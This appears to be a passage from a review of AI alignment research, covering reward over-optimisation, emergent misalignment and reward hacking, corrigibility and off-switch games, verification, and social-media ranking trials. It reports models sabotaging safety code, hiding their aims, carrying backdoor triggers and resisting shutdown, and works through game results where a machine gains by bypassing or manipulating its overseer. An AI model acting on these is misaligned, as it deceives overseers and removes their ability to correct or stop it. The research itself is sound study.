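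Under this formula, once feedback is the limiting factor, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should increase *K* in step with log *M*, because a smaller *K* wastes some of the feedback and a larger one risks over-optimising.

The formula fitted the experiments well. For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 57.1% for a straight-line relation with *M*. But log *M* without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so we can tell from that proxy's results that returns diminish steeply, but not the exact form. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The trend also held with random errors in a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* selection and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning. They haven't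 yet tested the relationship with human preferences or by training a policy.

All these systems were too weak to work against the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study that case theoretically. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and fully optimises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, such as the number of power cuts on an electricity grid. Under their conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the agent an impractical amount of information about what she wants. An untrained agent would be harmless, because even getting a change to the grid's software accepted takes skill. An agent whose capability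 was limited to the right level between these two extremes would do a lot of good.

This is the same rise and fall as in Gao's curves, with capability in place of the number of answers. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results cover any objective that today's industrial methods produce. The claim depends on the agent pursuing a fixed objective to the end, in a world where optimising an arbitrary goal would turn out far worse than doing nothing. The argument does not cover objectives that score actions instead of outcomes, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. It also does not cover an objective that people keep revising, provided that the agent lets them.

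### Behaviour that nobody trained for

So far, the system has done what its reward encouraged, but the reward left something out. Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, links the two problems by proposing that strong optimisation drives a model towards whatever its evaluator can't detect, which makes wider misbehaviour more likely. The experiments on the second problem don't depend on that theory and are easier to interpret without it.

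In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 short programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for code and the example answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained no opinions, threats or advice. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight questions they had selected, it gave answers they counted as misaligned about 20% of the time. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, and others gave dangerous advice in a friendly tone. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a longer list of questions they had registered in advance, the rate was about 6%.

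A comparison model trained on secure code stayed normal, so extra training on code wasn't the cause. A third model also stayed normal after training on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for that code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code therefore can't explain the change by itself. A plausible explanation is that the original model adjusted towards the kind of assistant that would give the answers it was trained on. An assistant that secretly sabotages a beginner's program has a bad character, unlike one that helps a teacher prepare a lesson. This would account for the difference between the groups, though nobody has confirmed that it is all that happens inside the network.

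Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Its other misbehaviour, too, appeared only when the phrase was present. A hospital that tested such a model without the phrase would miss this misbehaviour.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines a more realistic route than training a model on thousands of sabotaged programs. The researchers took programming tasks from Anthropic's own training of its Claude models, picking ones they knew a model could cheat on, for example by making a program exit early with the signal that means "all tests passed". They first gave a model documents that described such tricks, mixed in with other text, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests.

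The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its results worsened on every misalignment test the researchers ran, although nothing in the reward encouraged this. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a harmless answer.

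Ordinary safety training, based on human feedback about conversations, made the model look safer than it was. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Three other changes limited the spread of misalignment: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in the safety training, and adding a line to the training instructions that described cheating as acceptable in this setting. With that line, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, apparently because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is a cheat. This agrees with the result for the computer-security class in the earlier experiment.

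The third change also shows how sensitive training can be, since one sentence removed most of the harm while the tasks, the tricks and the reward stayed the same. The change counts as design because the instruction shaped the weights and was absent when the researchers tested the finished model. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite the spread as evidence that developers don't control which aims a model picks up. Someone more optimistic could cite the repair, which took only one sentence. But researchers found the repair because they looked for the problem in the right places, and the failure of conversational safety training shows how easily they could have missed it.

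Neither experiment shows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Anthropic's model had read descriptions of the tricks and was given tasks selected to include only those where cheating was possible. Reward hacking itself occurs in real development, and it appears to have contributed to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

If failures of this kind are common, repairing them one by one will take a lot of work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) gave this work to automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, which mitigated ten alignment failures. This is further evidence that changes to training can alter behaviour substantially. It also means that some of the people who would otherwise choose and check such changes may hand part of that job to another model.

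The evidence that design changes behaviour is therefore strong, and much of it comes from comparisons in which the researchers changed one thing. But there is almost no evidence about welfare. Gao and colleagues measured the score of a gold model, and Betley and colleagues counted bad answers to questions that no real user had asked. These experiments did not affect anyone's money or health. To estimate the harm from a 20% rate of bad answers, we would need to know who receives the answers, whether they believe them, and who else checks before anything happens.

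### Whose values the objective contains

Every result above assumes there is a true reward, a gold score or a behaviour that counts as good. In the triage example, the developer got its version of "good" from nurses. It could have asked patients, doctors or the people who pay for the hospital, and the same training procedure would have produced a different system.

Even a system that serves only one person has several possible targets. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose 2020 account Großmann summarises, distinguished a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system could satisfy any one of these and fail the others. For example, a man with chest pain might type "tell me it's nothing". His instruction is to reassure him, but his intention is to find out whether he is in danger. He would prefer not to go to hospital tonight, although going is in his interest.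 One of his values may be that beds should go to the sickest people first.

A single objective may not be able to represent what several people want. Suppose three nurses rank three possible replies, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each reply a number, and no three numbers can satisfy A > B > C > A. The usual method of fitting a reward to comparisons would give all three replies the same score, and a developer who looked only at the scores would think the nurses had no preference. This is an old problem in voting theory. Großmann cites work that uses related impossibility results to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand.

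*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values. Instead, the papers rely heavily on preferences, usually choices between two answers. The sample may exaggerate this, because it was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which are about training on human feedback. But those works are also the basis of much of today's practice. Smart and colleagues worry that developers are now replacing human raters with AI-written data and AI judges, which gives outsiders even fewer opportunities to object.

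LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not serve her well. Delegation can fail because the objective is wrong, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. Progress on one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A triage system could have a precise objective and open records and still serve the hospital's owners at the patients' expense. LaCroix points out that in predictive policing, biased arrest records distort the objective, and the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct it.

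LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance more than of engineering, and that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to get there. The argument is convincing about the choice of principals, but less so where LaCroix writes that an AI agent has no inherent values because people program its objectives. Betley's model praised the enslavement of humans, although nobody had programmed it to. An institution could settle whose values should count, by a procedure that everyone accepted, and still get a system that had learned something else.

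People who agree on the principals may also disagree about which dangers matter most. Jha and colleagues give the example of training that makes a model invent fewer facts. People who worry about misinformation will welcome it, but those who worry about a takeover may object because it makes the system more capable without making its aims safer.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), whose work Großmann also discusses, accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann thinks this is better than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that someone then has to define a fair process. That seems right, though the objection is weaker than it sounds, because courts and legislatures face the same difficulty and people still prefer some procedures to others.

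Better training methods can't make this choice, because someone has to make it before training starts. Gradient descent reduces the gap between a model's output and a target, whoever set the target. Someone also has to hire the raters who give human feedback, or write the principles a model is trained on. Russell's preference-learning machine would still need a rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's. Even a narrow fix can depend on such a judgement. Großmann mentions a well-known method for removing gender bias from the numerical representations of words that language software uses. It breaks the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". The researchers had to decide that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

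## Whether people can correct or stop a system

A hospital that finds a fault in its triage software can switch the software off and call the developer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regular human correction depends on people being able to intervene like this, and they had to assume that the robot wouldn't interfere. Managers, regulators and courts can still fix a bad design as long as people can correct the system. The best argument that design decides the outcome is that once people lose this ability, the aims the system has at that moment determine what happens next, and institutions have little control over it.

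### The argument for an uncorrectable system

Yudkowsky and Soares were working on this argument a decade before their book. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Yudkowsky among them, call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They expect very capable systems not to be corrigible by default, for reasons that come down to four premises:

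1. Programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt.
2. A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has an incentive to resist shutdown and correction.
3. A capable enough system will have ways to resist. It could disable the shutdown code, block the button, manipulate the programmers or build another system that has no button.
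4. People may then find it very difficult to correct the system without its cooperation.

"Incentive" here means only that an action raises the system's expected score on its goal, so a system can have one without a survival instinct. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

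Even if the system understood the goal its programmers had intended, switching to that goal would still score badly on the one it has. It might even do best by behaving as the programmers wished until they could no longer correct it, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that for AI to cause a disaster, its capabilities must first give it power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and people must then lose control of that power. They would rather stop systems from acquiring dangerous power at all. They think people who fear superintelligence are too pessimistic about this, and so rely on alignment to make an already powerful system safe.

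"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that organisations will do much of the work of keeping AI under control out of self-interest, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. A robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would withdraw it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Organisations can also audit and monitor systems, install circuit breakers, make actions reversible, and use simpler, more reliable AI to oversee more capable systems.

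These safeguards work well against a system that fails openly, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests and earn wider permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect it. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, researchers found misbehaviour that safety training had hidden.

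The reply also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An off switch would be much less useful if a system could persuade its operators to leave it on. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question.

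Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can obtain power that nobody gave it. Triage software that can only show a nurse a score has little chance of obtaining such power. An agent that writes and runs code has a greater chance. OpenAI's agents went beyond what their operators intended when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Whether a capable system would resist

Even a system that could resist shutdown might not do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the premise about self-preservation needs much more support than it has received. A system may have several aims, and staying on could help with one while conflicting with another, such as respect for people's wishes. The argument for expecting resistance must also hold in the cases that matter most, where staying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so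 anyone who expects resistance in those cases must assume that the system gives human welfare little weight or has other goals that outweigh it.

Thorstad doesn't think the formal results fill this gap. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and an agent that expects to do better by being switched off will try to press it. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also consider it bad to disobey.

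Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Suppose one of these functions would lead the system to shut down in some new situation. Another function, which swaps the value of being off with the value of a state the system can keep returning to, fits the training equally well. This second function will lead the system to stay on if it gives enough weight to rewards in the distant future. The more states the system can keep returning to, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

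Thorstad objects that trained models apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. This is a good objection to treating all those reward functions as equally likely, but models don't always carry over the right lesson, as Betley's experiment with insecure code showed. In tests, some current models have interfered with their own shutdown, though no serious harm was at stake and clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. So the premise is unproven, but Thorstad hasn't shown it to be false.

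### The off-switch game

Russell proposed making a machine uncertain about what people want, to remove its incentive to resist being corrected or stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, works out when this uncertainty would remove that incentive.

In the game, a robot can take an action that is worth *U* to a person. She knows *U*, but the robot only has a probability for each possible value. The robot's payoff is the same as hers. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits while she either allows it or switches the robot off. If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so she gets whichever is larger, *U* or 0. The average payoffs are therefore

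$$V_{\text{act}} = E[U] \qquad V_{\text{off}} = 0 \qquad V_{\text{defer}} = E[\max(U, 0)]$$

The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either of them, so its average is never less than 0 or the average of *U*. Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

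Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at rate *e*:

$$V_{\text{defer}} = 0.6(1 - e)(10) + 0.4\,e\,(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring is worth more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer to anyone who makes mistakes less often than it would.

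| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to that person, and does worse if the person ever makes a mistake. Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

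They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and let *C* be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring then beats the best alternative by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If her choices were unrelated to *U*, as a lightning strike on the switch would be, the first term would be zero and the robot would never gain by deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only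 five statistics.

The machine's incentive to defer therefore comes partly from design and partly from institutions. The developer influences how uncertain the machine is about people's wishes, and the hospital influences how often the nurse is right through her training, workload and time per case. If she approves everything without looking, deferring is worth 2 in the example, the same as acting. But the machine can only use its own estimate of her error rate. If that estimate is too high, the machine may bypass a good nurse, and better staffing won't change this until the estimate changes.

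Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a developer makes it more uncertain than that, it has a stronger incentive to defer but becomes less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Their game covers only one decision, and the person's choice is the machine's only source of information about *U*. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

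### When the overseer knows less than the machine

In the off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. Wiener's operator, who lacked the information to know when to use the switch, is more realistic. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

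| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses if she is running version 1.0, where agreeing has an average payoff of −1, and agrees if she is running version 2.0, where the average is +2. The plan's average payoff is therefore 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. That plan's average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than any other plan's.

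So even an assistant that shares its user's goals exactly may serve them best by bypassing her. But an outsider who saw it skip the check couldn't easily tell this from a case where the assistant was wrong about what she wanted.

If the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. A hospital could come close to this by showing the nurse everything the software used. More information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues found cases where partly closing the gap, by giving the person more information or the machine less, leads the machine to defer less often.

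### When the machine is uncertain about the wrong thing

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can make Russell's proposal fail. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goal from her behaviour. In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

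In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ, but it now calculates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the person then loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. This is more than the average gain she can get from the other 95%.

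Hard-coding the machine to stop on command works better. The person can order the safe action and then shut the machine down if it disobeys. Her payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it will take that route, and she again faces an expected loss. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small piece of verified software.

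A machine may be unable to learn the goal it needs even if its program has no errors. Suppose a nurse always sees the sickest patient first, and today the sickest patient is also the oldest. Her choice fits "sickest first" and "oldest first" equally well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves, for two possible goals, that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other, the machine can't become certain of the true goal from seeing a person's choice, however reliable that person is. Someone would have to show it a case where the best action differs between the two goals.

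### Writing obedience into the goal

A developer could instead give the machine a fixed goal that includes obeying a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for such a goal. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The obvious approach is to score the machine on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and to give it a reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that this gives the machine an incentive to manipulate people whenever *c* is too low or too high.

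For example, suppose the normal goal is worth 10 to the machine, having the button pressed is worth *c*, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press it. If the machine behaves honestly, its expected value is 5 + 0.5*c*. Suppose that by giving up 1 unit of the normal goal's value, it can deceive the programmers and cut the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so it does better by deceiving them than by being honest if *c* is below 7.75. If the same sacrifice could instead provoke them and raise the chance to 90%, its expected value would be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than honesty if *c* is above 10.25. In that case, the machine might do harm on purpose to get itself switched off.

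Between these values the machine has no reason to do either, but the range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation gets easier. The designer therefore has to make the machine indifferent to the button. Armstrong (2010) introduced this idea in *Utility indifference*, using the example of an AI watched by someone holding a detonator. Carey shows how fragile this indifference can be. In one version of his game, the machine can make a tiny gain by avoiding the switch, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, and this gain is enough to bring back the losses.

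Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception, because the machine would still gain by finding a kind of manipulation that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

Newer proposals claim to come closer to meeting all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that can be applied to any goal and meets four of them, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns successors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five in every environment where the machine can shut down, tamper with its reward, or gain from states that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi's design therefore uses five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring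 to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

The weights prevent a lower priority from outweighing a higher one. In the earlier example, the task is worth between −10 and 10. If the designer gives the task score a weight of 0.01, the task can change the total by at most 0.2. Acting without permission moves the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2 if that score has a weight of 1. Based on these two scores alone, without the other three, the robot defers no matter how often the person makes mistakes.

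Nayebi's robot defers however competent the overseer is, but her competence still affects the outcome. If she is wrong 70% of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 7 = −1, and Nayebi's robot still defers, whereas the robot in the original game would bypass her and get 2. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a system can have either without the other. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, he has to assume that the overseer always switches the robot off when that is the better choice, and that switching it off does no harm on average. A hospital that bought such a robot would depend even more on its nurses, because the robot would defer to them even when they were likely to be wrong.

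Other designs make agents more obedient but less effective. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained in simple grid worlds to collect coins without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. They did almost as well as possible for each length of run. But Thorstad gives an example in which pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five, which allows the agent to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while an agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist being stopped, and that depends on the disputed premise about self-preservation.

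### What verification can and can't establish

If a developer claims that its triage system is corrigible, the hospital might reasonably ask for proof. Großmann summarises results on how hard this is to prove. For a common type of neural network, checking that an alignment property holds for every possible input is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Nayebi proves that it is also undecidable whether an agent will stay corrigible after an attacker has altered it arbitrarily.

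These are worst-case results, as Großmann notes. The best-known undecidable question is whether a computer program will ever stop. No method can answer it for every program, but a program that counts to ten and then ends clearly will stop. Similarly, the results rule out a universal test for alignment, but they don't show that any particular system is misaligned or hard to check. Engineers verify important parts of ordinary software even though general questions about it are also undecidable.

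Developers can also make a system easier to check. Nayebi shows that a check is feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps. Carey suggests a small verified shutdown module. With one, the hospital might not need to prove anything about the whole network, provided the network can't get around the module.

Tests are weaker than proof because they can cover only some of the possible inputs. If the triage software handles 1,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar cases. With 100,000 patients a year, that still allows for up to 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the software behaves the same in tests as in use, which wouldn't be true of a deceptive system or of one with a hidden trigger like Betley's.

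A proof covers only the property that someone chose to write down. Even if a hospital had a proof that its software always obeys a shutdown order, it would still need someone on the night shift with the knowledge and authority to give that order.

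## Field experiments that changed the algorithm and left the setting alone

The cleanest evidence about how algorithm design affects people comes from systems that rank or score, such as those that order the posts in a social media feed. Researchers can show different users different rankings while the company, the law and each user's list of friends stay the same. If they assign users at random, the groups differ on average only in the algorithm, so any later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the algorithm.

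Some of these trials used a browser extension that reorders posts after the platform's own model has picked them. The extension is technically a layer added in deployment, but a platform could build the same rule into its own ranking, so the trials are still evidence about design.

### What engagement ranking selects

Platforms rank posts largely by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger, as a proxy for what she wants to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this proxy on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them in random order.

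The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. A shift of 0.17 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile.

Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it increased the proxy while selecting political tweets that users liked less.

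Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This made the timeline less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. Both versions had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so neither shows what a platform could do with all its posts.

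The audit measured reactions to single tweets minutes after people read them. Researchers have to keep people on a ranking for weeks to find out whether it changes what they believe over that time.

### Turning the algorithm off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the rest kept the default algorithm. The trial lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform.

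Users on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

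Two related trials on Facebook also found no effect on polarization. As Iyer describes them, one removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

The dispute over the chronological-feed trial concerns what Meta did to the comparison group. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed algorithm around the election, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The public doesn't know when most of these changes took effect or exactly what they did. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes some of them, using a leaked congressional memo he helped write. For example, Facebook demoted probable hate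 speech in proportion to its software's confidence, and demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud until 30 November.

Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the trial. As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy items and the algorithmic feed showed 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59/0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

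Guess and colleagues stand by their results, according to Jackson. The random assignment was sound, and the trial remains a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn, but it is much weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary algorithm. If the ordinary algorithm is more polarizing than the emergency version, switching users from it to a chronological feed might have had an effect that this trial could not detect.

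### Turning it on

Even without the emergency measures, taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years doesn't test how it first affected them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one.

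The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
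| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |

Apart from the last row, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The combined shift of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 40.9% held anti-Zelensky views afterwards, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

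Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People newly exposed to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Those who left it kept following the accounts they had followed while using it, so the algorithm still had some influence on their chronological feeds. This would explain why Guess and colleagues found such small effects when they switched the algorithm off.

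Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to new content from people who had accepted the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other measured traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The estimates for switching the algorithm on also come from only about 1,200 people. And because the results depend on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023, another owner's algorithm might have shifted opinions in a different direction or not at all.

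If the explanation is right, going back to the old rule for choosing posts wouldn't fully undo a bad design, because it wouldn't restore the user's old list of accounts.

### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Switching to a chronological feed changes hundreds of things about what a person sees, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower change. A browser extension sent each post in a participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

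The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use and then seven of reranking, and 1,256 people completed it. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

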